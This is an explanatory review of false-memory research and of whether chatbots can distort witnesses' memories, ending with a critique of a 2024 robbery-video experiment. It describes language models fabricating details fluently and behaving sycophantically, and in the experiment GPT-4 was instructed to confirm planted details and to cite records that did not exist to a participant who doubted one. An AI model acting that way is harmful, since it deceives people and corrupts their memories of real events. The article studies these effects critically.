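# Can conversational AI implant or distort people's memories of events?

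## What a false memory is, and how one is measured

A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen, or that happened differently. People form false memories on their own, but psychologists have spent about fifty years studying the ones that other people cause. For example, a police officer mentions a detail the witness never saw, or a therapist suggests an episode from childhood, and the person later reports it as their own memory. Chatbots can now make similar suggestions when they answer questions about past events, summarise them, or ask people about them and comment on the replies. How much this changes what people remember depends partly on the software and partly on human memory, which researchers have studied for far longer.

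### Rebuilding an event

The brain keeps partial traces of an event, and a person remembering it builds an account from those traces, their expectations of how such events go, and what they have learned since. *Visual memory* (Woodman and Polyn, 2026) describes a simple laboratory example of how later information affects recall. People learn arbitrary pairs such as frog-41 and bathtub-18, then a second list that pairs the same words with new numbers, such as frog-75 and bathtub-52. They recall the first list less well than people whose second list shared no words with it, and some of their mistakes are numbers from the second list that they believe they learned in the first. They still get a fair number right, so the new list has not simply overwritten the old one. Woodman and Polyn add that many memory researchers regard this mixing as useful most of the time, as when someone bitten by a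 neighbour's dog needs to stop thinking of it as a dog to pet.

Expectations can alter a memory because people often remember the meaning of an event but forget the details. A witness may remember that a thief carried a tool but not which tool. Brassil, O'Mahony and Greene (2024) explain in *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* that "some tool" fits a spanner and a screwdriver equally well, so the memory doesn't contradict a wrong suggestion. According to *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*, the theory behind this account also predicts that exact details fade faster than meaning, which would make an old memory easier to distort than a recent one.

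Memories also don't record where they came from, so people have to infer the source from what the memory is like. Psychologists use the term source monitoring for working out whether a remembered detail came from the event itself, a later conversation or somewhere else. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news report but no pictures. They will probably conclude that they heard it on the radio rather than saw it on television. Such inferences are usually right, but they fail when a detail from one source has the qualities of another. For example, a witness might read that the thief had a screwdriver, picture the scene, and weeks later mistake the imagined scene for something they saw. An excellent memory doesn't prevent this. In a study cited by Brassil and colleagues, people who can recall their own lives in great detail also picked up false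 details.

### What can lie behind a wrong answer

Suppose a thief carried a spanner, someone later mentioned a screwdriver to a witness, and the witness answers "a screwdriver" when an interviewer asks what the thief carried. That answer can reflect four different things, and much of the argument about false memory comes from confusing them.

The witness may simply be going along with the questioner. In *In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI*, Allan, Oren and colleagues (2021) say people conform either because they want agreement or because they think the other party knows better. Their participants looked at pictures of household scenes and then answered two-option questions about them, sometimes after seeing a choice that supposedly came from an image-recognition AI or a human partner. Participants' answers moved towards the choice they were shown. In the first experiment, the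 answers moved further when people had seen the scene for thirty seconds instead of two minutes, and the pattern was much the same for the AI and the human. Because people answered right after seeing the other choice, these results show influence on a response but leave open whether anyone's memory of the scene had changed.

The witness may also be guessing. If they never noticed the tool, they have no memory of it to distort, and they will answer "screwdriver" if that is the only tool that comes to mind. Some researchers think much of what looks like altered memory is this kind of guessing.

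A witness may believe that a thief had a screwdriver without recollecting it, just as most people are certain they had a first birthday but remember nothing about it. In ordinary speech, "I remember" can mean either belief or recollection, and this can badly inflate the measured rate of false memories. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (Brewin and Andrews, 2016) describes a study that asked people about film of the assassination of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn, although no such film exists. Two-thirds of the participants seemed to say they remembered it, but closer questioning showed that 80% of them meant only that they believed it existed, which leaves about 13% of all participants with anything like a recollection.

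The remaining case is recollection, in which the witness remembers seeing the screwdriver in the thief's hand. This is what most people mean by "false memory". Brewin and Andrews call a memory "full" only if the person has a recollective experience, usually with imagery, and trusts it as a true record. They call an image "partial" if the person has not shown confidence in it.

People usually believe what they remember. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* reports an earlier study in which people rated ten possible childhood events for plausibility, belief and memory. They nearly always believed the events they remembered and found the events they believed plausible. The psychologist Jean Piaget was one exception. He had a vivid memory of his nanny fighting off a man who tried to kidnap him, but as an adult he learned that she had invented the story. According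 to *Unringing the bell*, he stopped believing it but could still picture the scene. *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* says that studies of such cases suggest contradiction from other people changes belief more easily than it changes recollection. So a correction may stop someone from believing a false detail but still leave them with an image of it.

### What the common measures pick up

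Researchers can't observe a memory directly. They have answers to questions, and the form of the question limits what an answer can show.

| Measure | What the witness does | What a wrong answer can show |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no rating | Accepts or rejects a detail: "Did he carry a screwdriver?" | That the witness made an error. All four explanations stay open, and saying yes takes the least effort. |
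| Forced choice | Picks one of several listed options | That the witness made an error. The number of options gives an estimate of how often pure guessing succeeds. Belief and recollection look the same. |
| Free recall | Describes the event in their own words | That the witness volunteered the detail, which makes guessing less likely. Sensory description points towards recollection. Silence about a detail is hard to interpret. |
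| Source test | States whether the detail came from the event, a later account or both | Whether the witness places the detail in the event itself. This comes closest to recollection, though a guess or a firm belief can produce the same answer. |
| Confidence rating | Rates how sure they are | Low ratings expose guesses and some cases of going along. High ratings fit belief and recollection equally well. |

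Confidence does not separate true memories from false ones. Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, cite earlier experiments in which people were as confident about false details they had picked up as about correct ones. Many studies of childhood events use a scale from 1, "definitely did not happen", to 8, "definitely did happen", which measures belief rather than imagery. Brewin and Andrews also point out that the average on such a scale can rise but stay in the lower half. People have then become slightly less sure that the event *didn't* happen, which is weak grounds for saying they have a false memory.

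The source test has a different drawback. It changes what it measures. Smołka and Rubínová note that false information usually has less influence when people have to decide where each detail came from. An experiment that includes source questions may therefore find less distortion than an ordinary conversation would cause, since few people stop mid-conversation to ask themselves where they got a detail.

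### The three-stage experiment

Most of the evidence on altered details comes from one experimental design. People first witness an event, usually in a short film. They then receive information about it that includes one or more planted details, which are false details introduced by the experimenters. Finally, they take a memory test on the original event that covers the planted details. The misinformation effect is the drop in memory accuracy after a person receives false information about an event they witnessed.

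Researchers need a baseline to measure a drop in accuracy. People forget tools, colours and places without being misled, and some would say "screwdriver" even if nobody had mentioned one. A comparison group watches the same film and takes the same test but receives no false information, so its errors show how many mistakes come from ordinary forgetting and guessing. Brassil and colleagues excluded studies without such a control from their review. Experimenters can also use each participant as their own control by planting false details about some items and not others.

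Smołka and Rubínová used that method. Their participants, 298 in the final analysis, watched four films of surveillance missions and then a video in which a supposed fellow agent recounted the first mission. The agent described two of eight details correctly and two vaguely ("somewhere" for a train station café), replaced two with details from one of the other missions, and replaced two with details from none of them, such as a coach station. The details treated in each way varied between participants, so that one especially memorable detail could not skew the result. Participants then did free recall, answered specific questions and took a multiple-choice test. They rated their confidence in their answers to the specific questions and the multiple-choice test, which also included questions about where their memories came from. The study found a misinformation effect, and participants had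 more difficulty resisting false details that they had seen in another mission.

Half of the participants also read a warning before being tested that other people's reports can contain mistakes. The warning reduced errors in the multiple-choice test but not in the other two. If the experimenters had used only one of the three tests, their conclusion about whether the warning works would have depended on which one they chose. The multiple-choice test always came last, so the order of the tests, as well as their type, may have contributed to the difference.

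Even with a good comparison group, a misinformation effect does not prove that the misinformation affected the original memory. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 witnesses, 40 people remember the spanner and 60 never noticed the tool. The test offers "spanner" or "screwdriver". In the comparison group, the 60 guess and 30 are right, so the group scores 70. In the misled group, 30 of the 60 remember the word "screwdriver" from the later account and choose it. The other 30 guess and 15 are right, so the group scores 55, which is 15 points lower even though nobody has lost a memory.

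The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza made an argument of this kind in 1985 and changed the test to deal with it. They removed the planted detail from the options, so witnesses choose between, say, "spanner" and "hammer". Both groups in the example would now score 70, and any gap in a real experiment would have to come from damage to the original memory. McCloskey and Zaragoza found no gap. Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985) replied in *The fate of memory* that the changed test might be too insensitive to reveal one. In the invented example, if the false account wiped out the memories of 10 of the 40 people who had noticed the spanner, those 10 would have to guess and 5 would guess right. The score would fall only from 70 to 65, a difference that is easy to miss.

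The dispute matters a great deal for correcting a witness's statement, even though the statement is wrong either way. A witness who was only going along with a suggestion, or who filled a gap, may give a better answer to a more careful interviewer, but no style of questioning will bring back the original detail once it has gone from memory.

### A changed detail and an invented event

Whole-event implantation means leading a person to remember an entire experience that never took place, rather than to misremember one detail, such as a screwdriver in place of a spanner. In the best-known example with pictures, which Woodman and Polyn describe, experimenters edited childhood photographs so that participants appeared to be riding in a hot-air balloon. Relatives had confirmed that no such ride took place. The experimenters interviewed each person three times over one to two weeks, and by the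 end some gave vivid details of the flight.

An experiment in which a chatbot changes the colour of a car in people's reports is weak evidence that a chatbot could make them remember a whole event that never happened. Brassil and colleagues report that the different kinds of false memory correlate only very weakly, so picking up a wrong detail from a conversation doesn't mean that a person is likely to form a false memory of a whole event. Researchers also measure the two differently. They can score a detail as right or wrong on a test, but for a whole event they usually read what the participant said and judge whether it amounts to a memory. Brewin and Andrews show how much the criteria for that judgement differ. One team counted a "partial memory" when people described images connected with the event without seeming to experience them as memories of it. Another called a memory "clear" only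 if participants reported the event itself, added further details that fitted it and said that they were remembering it. Success rates for implantation depend heavily on which criteria researchers choose.

### Questions, feedback and language models

A question can introduce false information. A leading question suggests its answer or assumes a fact the person has not mentioned. For example, "Which hand was the screwdriver in?" assumes that there was a screwdriver. An open question, such as "Tell me everything you saw," asks for an account in the person's own words and supplies no detail. After the answer, an interviewer may also give confirmatory feedback, which means telling the person that their answer is right or fits other evidence. Saying "Yes, that matches what we have" adds no detail, but it gives a hesitant witness a reason to stop doubting their answer.

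A chatbot can do any of this, and the risk depends on how it works. A scripted chatbot asks fixed questions, so it can ask a leading question only if somebody wrote one into the script, and a careful reader can find it beforehand. A generative chatbot composes its replies during the conversation, so nobody can check its questions in advance. It uses a large language model (LLM), as current chatbots do. The model learns from an enormous quantity of writing to predict what text is likely to come next, and developers then train it further to give answers that people find helpful.

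LLMs sometimes state false things fluently, which matters for memory. A model that summarises a witness's account of a robbery may add a getaway car because stories about robberies tend to have one, and the car will appear in the same assured prose as what the witness actually said. Human speakers often hesitate when they are unsure, which helps listeners judge how far to trust them, but a chatbot's text may contain no such hint.

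The other habit is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Training can encourage it, since people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. In a conversation about a past event, a sycophantic model is likely to give confirmatory feedback without evidence. For example, a witness types that the man *might* have had a gun, and the chatbot, which has seen no film or police file, replies that this is an important detail and asks what kind of gun it was.

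## Experiments in which people mislead one another

Psychologists showed in 1974 that changing one verb in a question could change what witnesses reported a week later. Since then, researchers have had people mislead one another through questions, written accounts and conversation. Their results provide a baseline for AI, because the share of a chatbot's errors that people adopt is hard to interpret without knowing what share they would adopt from another person.

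### A stronger verb

In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film the students described the accident and answered questions, including one about how fast the cars were going when they hit each other. Nine students read the word "hit", and the others read "smashed", "collided", "bumped" or "contacted" in its place. The average estimate was 40.8 mph for "smashed", 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The true speed made much less difference. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the students put a 20 mph crash at 37.7 mph and one of the 40 mph crashes at 36.1.

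These estimates don't show that anyone's memory changed, since a student wavering between 30 and 40 could have picked the number that better fit the verb. Loftus and Palmer reasoned that if "smashed" had made the remembered accident worse, people should also remember other things that go with a bad crash. They showed a new film to 150 students, then asked 50 about the speed using "smashed", asked 50 using "hit", and didn't ask the other 50 about speed. A week later, they asked all the students whether they had seen any broken glass. The film contained none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the group not asked about speed.

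About 12% of people reported glass without prompting, and "smashed" added another 20 percentage points. Part of this increase could have come from the speed estimates, because people who think a crash was fast will expect glass. But even among students who gave similar estimates, those who had read "smashed" were more likely to report glass, by about 12 points on average. We can't tell from the experiment whether they pictured the glass, because a student who accepts that the cars smashed into each other may work out that there must have been glass and tick "yes".

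Nobody mentioned glass to these students before the final questions. They added it themselves after reading a word that was too strong, so checking the first set of questions for false objects would not have revealed the problem.

### The stop sign and the yield sign

In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) used a question to plant a specific false detail. They showed 195 students a series of slides in which a red Datsun stops at a junction, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. About half saw a stop sign at the junction and the rest saw a yield sign. The students then answered twenty questions, including whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was at the stop sign (or, for other students, the yield sign). The sign in the question matched the slides for 95 students and contradicted them for 100. After twenty minutes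 of unrelated reading, the students saw pairs of slides and tried to pick the one they had seen before. Among those whose question mentioned the correct sign, 75% picked the right slide, compared with 41% of those whose question mentioned the wrong one.

Guessing would give 50%, so the question had led some people to choose the wrong sign. The 34-point gap exaggerates the harm, though, because reading about the correct sign probably helped the other group. Another experiment in the series used a neutral comparison. Participants saw slides with details such as a pair of skis leaning against a tree, then read an account supposedly written by someone who had looked at the slides for longer. When the account mentioned a wrong object, such as a shovel, 55.3% later picked the right slide, compared with 70.8% when it mentioned no such object. Loftus and colleagues suspected that shovels misled people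 less than road signs did because the shovel a reader imagines may look nothing like the one in the test, whereas all stop signs look the same.

They also checked whether people were just going along with the questionnaire. After a similar test, they explained the purpose of the study and asked 90 participants which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 who had read about the wrong sign and then chosen it, only two said they had seen one sign and read about the other. This suggests that few had knowingly given a false answer, but people who have just chosen a sign may be reluctant to change their answer.

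Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, repeated the experiment online with a car accident made in the video game Grand Theft Auto and false statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Misled participants again reported the correct sign less often. To make going along with the statements less attractive, the team then offered four answers instead of two and had people bet points according to their confidence. The effect shrank but did not disappear. Compliance therefore seems to explain part of the classic result, but because the team made both changes at once, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

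### Witnesses who talk to each other

Real witnesses often get their wrong details from other witnesses. Memory conformity, also called social contagion of memory, means that one person's account of a shared event changes what another person reports or remembers. Roediger, Meade and Bergman studied it in 2001 using a confederate, a person who poses as a participant but works for the experimenters. *Online misinformation can distort witnesses' memories* (Kękuś, Szpitalak and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. Each participant looked at household scenes with the confederate, and the two then recalled the scenes together. The confederate named some things that weren't there. When later tested alone, participants wrongly recalled many of these items.

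Two of the three researchers followed this up in 2002 with four experiments. Participants still picked up the confederate's errors when the experimenters warned them that the other person's answers might give them false memories. They did so even when the test let them say that an item had come from the other person. More people included an error in their recall when the confederate had suggested it more often. On a test of recognition and source, participants adopted more errors from a real confederate than from a simulated one. This comparison is directly relevant to machines, and other researchers have since used robots as confederates.

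A confederate follows a script, which makes the experiment easier to control but the conversation artificial. Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) instead had pairs of real participants mislead each other. A partition separated the two people while they watched different versions of an event, and each believed the other had seen the same one. When they talked afterwards, both could sincerely describe something their partner had never seen. Other researchers have used polarised glasses so that two people sitting side by side see different films on the same screen.

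Kękuś and colleagues ran this kind of experiment over video calls. The two people in each of 36 pairs watched different versions of a short film at home. For example, a thief put on a red cap in one version and a black cap in the other. Each pair then answered twelve questions together, four of them about details that differed, before each person took a recognition test alone. People did worse on details where their partner had contradicted what they saw.

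Recordings of the calls show that when listeners let a wrong detail pass, they usually got that item wrong in the later test, and when they questioned it, they usually got it right. Speaking up may protect a memory, but people who clearly remember a red cap are also the most likely to object when someone says it was black. An experimenter would have to decide at random who objects to find out whether objecting helps.

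### Why people adopt a partner's answer

Psychologists call it normative influence when people conform for the sake of agreement, and informational influence when they conform because the other person seems more likely to be right. Normative influence depends on how the consequences of disagreeing compare with those of being wrong. Kękuś and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment that varied the consequences of being wrong. Some participants believed they were in a pilot study. Others believed that police and courts would use the results and that the most accurate people would win money. Twice as many people in the first group as in the second gave in to wrong answers.

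Informational influence depends on how good people think their own memory is compared with their partner's. In an earlier study that Allan and colleagues describe, participants believed their partner had looked at each picture for either twice as long as they had or half as long. When participants saw the pictures only briefly, they remembered them less well and relied more on a partner who had supposedly looked for longer, but no more on one who had supposedly looked for less time. An experiment on a beach, which Kękuś and colleagues also cite, fits the same pattern. A confederate approached small groups and spoke to one member of each. An experimenter then showed the group a line-up that didn't include the confederate. People were more likely to copy the first answer if it came from the person who had spoken to the confederate.

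A private test helps to separate these influences because nobody is there to please. Suppose that 100 people hear a partner wrongly say that the thief's cap was black. 40 of them also say "black" with the partner present, but only 25 do when they answer alone at a computer an hour later. The 15 who changed their answer were probably being polite the first time. The other 25 may trust their partner's word over their own memory, or they may now remember a black cap, and the private test cannot distinguish between the two. The experimenter could then tell them that the partner made mistakes and ask them to report only what they saw. If 10 people still describe a black cap in the film, they are the most likely to have a false memory.

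The numbers are invented, and real cases are less clear-cut. For example, someone who has said "black" aloud may repeat it in private just to be consistent. But the order of the steps matters for studies of AI too. An experiment that records only what people answer while a chatbot's suggestion is on the screen produces only a figure like the 40, with no later private answers to compare it with.

### Did misled witnesses ever store the detail?

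Private tests don't address McCloskey and Zaragoza's objection that many misled witnesses may never have noticed the sign or the tool. Their modified test leaves the planted detail out of the options, so only damage to a stored memory can lower the misled group's score. They found that the misled group scored no lower.

One check on how many people had stored the detail comes from the 1978 study, in which Loftus and colleagues asked 90 people to fill in a diagram of the accident straight after seeing the slides. When the diagram included a car near the junction, which drew attention to that spot, 60% of those who had seen a stop sign drew or named it correctly, as did 52% of those who had seen a yield sign. So at least half had stored the sign. Some of the others may have stored it too weakly to draw, but many may not have stored it at all, leaving a gap that later misinformation could fill.

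Other researchers ran the modified test many more times, and some found a difference where McCloskey and Zaragoza had not. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, cite a 1994 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, which found a small but reliable drop in accuracy on the modified test. In one experiment, misled people were as accurate as the comparison group on this test but took longer to answer, whether they answered correctly or not, so the false detail was still interfering in some way.

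Misinformation could overwrite the original memory or block access to it. Alternatively, both memories may survive, and people may report the one that comes to mind more easily, which is often the newer one. Wiechert and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by presenting the misleading version before the original. They then found no misinformation effect on their two-option test. They read this as support for overwriting or blocking, but they warn that the reversed order itself may have produced the result.

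These results suggest that false information interferes with stored memories, but that this interference explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy on ordinary tests. Gap-filling, trust in the source and compliance probably explain much of the rest.

### How large the effect is, and what increases it

*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, the largest attempt so far to measure the effect, is a meta-analysis of 480 studies published between 1975 and 2025, with 59,079 participants. The average effect was 0.735 standard deviations, which would put a typical misled person below about three-quarters of the comparison group. But results differed greatly between experiments. If the underlying effects followed a bell curve with the spread the analysis estimates, roughly a fifth of them would be zero or reversed. An AI study that finds a stronger or weaker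 effect than the human average therefore may not tell us much about AI. The fairest comparison uses the same event, false details and test, with a person as the source in one group and an AI in the other.

The rate of false memories also depends on the type of test. In an experiment reported in *Shared memories of event details in the human brain*, people recalled events twice, and a planted detail counted as a false memory only if it appeared in the final recall but not the first. The false-memory rate was 6.78%, compared with 16.59% for correct details that people gave both times. The false-memory rate was much higher in the forced choices between road signs, where more than half of the misled students chose wrongly.

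Delay generally makes people easier to mislead. In their largest experiment, with 648 students, Loftus and colleagues varied the time between the slides and the test from nothing to a week. They gave the misleading question either straight after the slides or just before the test. Students who had read nothing about a sign got up to 87% right when tested immediately but were guessing by the second day. Among misled students tested after twenty minutes or more, 46% were right if the misleading question had come early and 31.5% if it had come just before the test. The late question also left students more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

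The usual explanation for why later misinformation misleads people more is that people resist a false detail if they notice at once that it contradicts their memory, and they are less likely to notice when the memory has faded. However, a 1977 experiment by another team found that early misinformation misled people more. The false detail in that experiment was the name of a famous person, about whom participants already knew a lot, whereas the sign was a minor detail at the edge of the scene. Neither team could explain why this difference should reverse the result.

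An experiment published in 1979 found that people resisted an obviously false claim, and that meeting one seemed to make them more resistant to subtler errors as well. O'Donnell and Chan (2025) repeated the experiment in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*. Loftus (2025), who ran the original, reports in *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?* that they found neither effect. So it isn't safe to assume that people will catch a chatbot's most obvious mistakes, or that catching one will make them more wary of the others.

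People are also more easily misled by sources they trust. Blank and Launay describe a 1980 experiment in which the effect almost disappeared when the false details came from the lawyer of a driver involved in the accident. In the household-scene experiments by Allan and colleagues, people followed a partner more if the experimenters described that partner as right eight times out of ten instead of six. They also followed individual answers more when these were labelled "very likely" rather than "as likely as not". In both comparisons, the partner was right only half the time, so a claim of reliability alone was enough to influence people's answers. This was true with both human and AI partners.

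An interviewer can strengthen a false memory by confirming an answer the witness made up, without adding any detail. Zaragoza and colleagues (2001) showed people a film and then pressed them to answer questions about things that had not happened in it. Participants had to make up an answer even if they protested that they didn't know. The interviewer confirmed some of these invented answers and responded neutrally to others. Participants later falsely remembered more of the confirmed answers as part of the film, and they were more confident about them. They were also more likely to mention the confirmed answers unprompted when they described the film again weeks later.

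Misleading information can change how people judge an event while barely changing their memory of its details. In *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch*, Battista, Lanciano and colleagues (2026) showed 184 students a video in which a professor briefly touches a student while helping with a computer mouse or a book. The next day, half of the participants read that students had accused the professor of inappropriate touching, and the others read a neutral report. The accusation slightly raised memory errors in free recall and had no clear effect on answers to specific questions. Among those who had watched a male professor with a female student, errors rose from 4% to 5% of the scorable details after the accusation and fell from 4% to 3% after the neutral report. Judgements changed more in this group. Ratings of how severely the professor should be punished rose from 4.8 to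 5.8 out of 10 after the accusation and fell from 4.3 to 4.0 after the neutral report.

### Warnings before and after

The most studied defence is to warn people that what they hear or read may be wrong. In an early experiment by Greene, Flynn and Loftus (1982), described by Blank and Launay, participants read a false report supposedly written by a police cadet. Some learned before reading it that the cadet was inexperienced, and others learned this afterwards. The early warning reduced the misinformation effect but did not remove it, while the late warning had no effect.

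Later experiments were kinder to late warnings. Blank and Launay pooled 25 publications in which the warning came after the misinformation and immediately before the memory test. On average, these warnings cut the misinformation effect to less than half its size. The meta-analysis of fifty years of research also found that warnings after misinformation significantly reduced the effect. The cadet experiment may have failed because its warning was mild. Warnings vary a good deal in how much they reveal:

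| What the warning tells people | Example from the experiments |
|---|---|
| The account may contain errors | An inexperienced cadet wrote the report |
| The account does contain errors | Some items in the earlier questions were not in the slides |
| Nothing in the account is a correct answer | No question on the test has its right answer in the story |
| One named detail is false | The woman did not have cereal with her breakfast |

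The misinformation effect almost disappeared in the cereal experiment. Warnings also seemed to work especially well when experimenters explained why they had planted false details. Outside a laboratory, an interviewer usually knows only that a witness has talked to somebody or read something, and so can give only the vaguest warning in the table. Smołka and Rubínová used a similar warning, which helped in a multiple-choice test but not when people answered in their own words.

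The success of late warnings also bears on the argument about lost memories, because a warning given just before the test can't restore a detail that is gone. If the warning helps people answer correctly, many of them could still remember the original detail and had been relying on the account out of trust or convenience. In a two-option test, however, a person who learns that the account was wrong can reject "yield sign" and choose the stop sign without remembering it.

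Blank and Launay left early warnings out of their analysis, partly because police can rarely know that a witness is about to hear something false. But chatbot developers know that their chatbots sometimes make things up, so they can warn people before the conversation starts.

Warnings can also make people reject some true details because the discredited account mentioned them, a result known as the tainted truth effect. Smołka and Rubínová describe earlier experiments that found this. Blank and Launay found almost no loss of accuracy on the comparison items in their studies, so warnings seem to reduce accuracy mainly for true details that the other source repeated. A witness who has discussed an event with a mostly accurate chatbot could have many such details.

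## The robbery-video experiment with an AI police interviewer

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Elizabeth Loftus, ran what appears to be the first experiment on whether a generative chatbot can mislead witnesses the way a human interviewer can (*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, 2024).

### The video and the questions

The team recruited 200 adults online and told them only that it was studying what happens when people view coverage of a crime. Everyone watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of a real armed robbery at a supermarket, without being able to pause it. They then rated their emotions and played Pac-Man for another two and a half minutes, after which the team randomly assigned them to four groups of 50.

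The control group answered no questions at this stage. The survey group filled in an online form with 25 yes/no questions about the robbery. The third group answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot, which did not comment on their answers. The fourth group answered them from a generative chatbot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 model to comment on each answer. Both chatbot groups believed they were talking to an AI police chatbot.

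Five of the 25 questions were leading. They falsely implied that the robbers came by car, one of them brandished a knife, the cash went into a backpack, one robber wore a brown hoodie and one had a tattoo. Each question mentioned the false detail in passing while asking about something else. For example, one asked about a security camera at the spot "where the robbers dropped off the car". The robbers had arrived on foot, but a participant could say yes or no to the camera without thinking about the car.

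After a second short break, all four groups answered 25 test questions on a scale from 1 ("definitely no") to 7 ("definitely yes"). Five of the questions, such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?", were directly about the planted details. A week later, 194 of the 200 participants took the same test again.

### What GPT-4 had to say

The researchers deliberately had GPT-4 mislead participants, instructing it to assess each answer in up to 60 words. If the answer was correct or matched a planted detail, GPT-4 used phrases such as "in line with the evidence". If the answer contradicted what the chatbot was treating as fact, it used phrases such as "not consistent with what most people said". The instructions also called for further detail four times in five, and for GPT-4 to stress the detail's importance one time in five.

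In one of the two exchanges that Chan and colleagues print, a participant answered "yes" to the question about the camera, agreeing only that there was one. The chatbot replied "Your answer is correct" and repeated that the robbers had dropped off a car. It added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle and perhaps the robbers' faces, and it called the participant's attention to detail "commendable".

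The other exchange began with a question about the robber "with the tattoo". The participant typed, "I'm not sure there was a robber with a tattoo." The chatbot answered, "Your response does not coincide with the records we have," and said that the tattoo was easy to miss and that few people had noticed it. In the test, this participant reported seeing a tattoo. The paper doesn't report how many people objected to a planted detail and later accepted it, so the exchange shows only that this can happen.

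Chan and colleagues suggest that sycophancy was a critical factor in people's confidence, but the tattoo exchange doesn't fit that explanation. A sycophantic chatbot would have agreed with a participant who doubted the tattoo, but this one defended the planted detail and cited records that didn't exist. The experiment therefore tests a deliberately misleading interviewer that claims to know the answers. It doesn't show how often GPT-4, or any newer model, would mislead a witness without being instructed to.

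### How many planted details people accepted

| Group | Planted details accepted at once | Planted details accepted after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Control (no questions before the test) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Each group of 50 people was tested on five planted details, for a total of 250 answers per group. In the first test, 91 of the generative chatbot group's answers were wrong, compared with 27 in the control group. Nobody had misled the control group, but its members may have misremembered the hoodie or guessed that a robber would bring a bag. The interview therefore seems to have caused about 64 of the chatbot group's 91 errors.

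The meta-analysis of fifty years of research found an average misinformation effect of 0.735 standard deviations. In this experiment, the immediate effect relative to the control group, calculated from the published averages and spreads, was about 0.6 standard deviations for the survey, 0.7 for the scripted chatbot and 1.2 for the generative chatbot. So the questions alone had a fairly ordinary effect, and adding GPT-4's comments made it unusually large. After a week, the generative chatbot's effect was about 0.7, close to the average for the older studies.

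### The second test

The study's best-known result comes from the first test, in which the generative chatbot produced 3.4 times as many false memories as the control condition (36.4% versus 10.8%). After a week, the ratio was 1.8 (36.8% versus 20.4%). The generative chatbot group had hardly changed, but the control group made almost twice as many errors as before, so the gap shrank from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points.

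Ordinary forgetting probably explains some of the control group's decline. The first test may also have contributed, because it asked these participants whether they had seen a car, a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie and a tattoo, details they had not come across before. A week later, some may have remembered the idea of a robber with a tattoo but forgotten that it came from a test question.

Chan and colleagues instead suggest that false memories from chatbots may be more stable, because errors rose significantly in the control and survey groups but not in either chatbot group. But this pattern doesn't establish that the groups changed by different amounts. That requires a direct comparison of the changes, which the paper doesn't report. The generative chatbot group also had less room to get worse, since many of the people inclined to accept a planted detail had already done so. A group's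 average can also stay steady while some people drop a false detail and others pick one up.

The supplement gives a p-value for each pair of groups at each test. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Comparison | p-value at once | p-value after a week |
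|---|---|---|
| Generative chatbot and control | below 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Generative chatbot and survey | 0.012 | 0.148 |
| Generative chatbot and scripted chatbot | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| Scripted chatbot and survey | 0.594 | 0.678 |
| Survey and control | 0.006 | 0.093 |
| Scripted chatbot and control | 0.001 | 0.123 |

After a week, the generative chatbot group differed significantly from the control group but not from the other chatbot group or the written-form group. GPT-4's comments may still have had an effect, because the gap between the two chatbots barely changed, from 9.6 to 8.4 percentage points, and groups of about 50 are too small to measure a gap of that size with much certainty. But the claim that a generative chatbot distorts memory more than a written form is well supported only for the first few minutes.

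Even the immediate difference between the two chatbots is uncertain, because its statistical significance depends on how the p-values are adjusted. Making six comparisons raises the probability that at least one will be significant by chance, so researchers adjust their p-values upwards. The paper's methods section lists a strict adjustment, Bonferroni, but its results section lists a milder one, Benjamini–Hochberg. The published p-values fit the milder one. Reversing it and applying Bonferroni gives about 0.046 for the generative chatbot against the survey, which is barely significant, and about 0.20 for the generative chatbot against the scripted one, which is not significant. The generative chatbot's difference from the control group is significant under either method.

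### What separates the groups

The scripted and generative chatbots asked the same questions under the same police label, which makes this the most informative comparison in the study. However, the two groups differed in several ways at once. Only the generative chatbot:

- wrote its own text
- told people that their answers fitted the evidence
- told people who disagreed that their answers did not
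- mentioned the planted details a second time
- added further details that made them more believable

Any of these could have produced the extra errors, and most of them don't require AI. Confirmatory feedback from a human interviewer strengthens false memories, as the experiments with forced answers showed, and so does repetition. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *The history of an idea*, describe a 1996 experiment in which people watched a film of a burglary and a police chase, then answered questions that mentioned false details either once or three times. People were more likely to accept the details mentioned three times. A scripted chatbot that answered every "yes" with a fixed line such as "That matches our records: they came by car" might therefore have caused as many errors as GPT-4. The robbery-video experiment had no such group, so it can't show that text written by a language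 model is especially misleading.

The scripted and generative chatbots both used a chat window and were presented as police, unlike the survey. The scripted chatbot group accepted slightly more planted details than the survey group in the first test and slightly fewer in the second, but neither difference was significant. Presenting the interviewer as an AI police officer therefore seems to have added little on its own. It may have mattered more once the chatbot talked about records and evidence, since people expect the police to have both.

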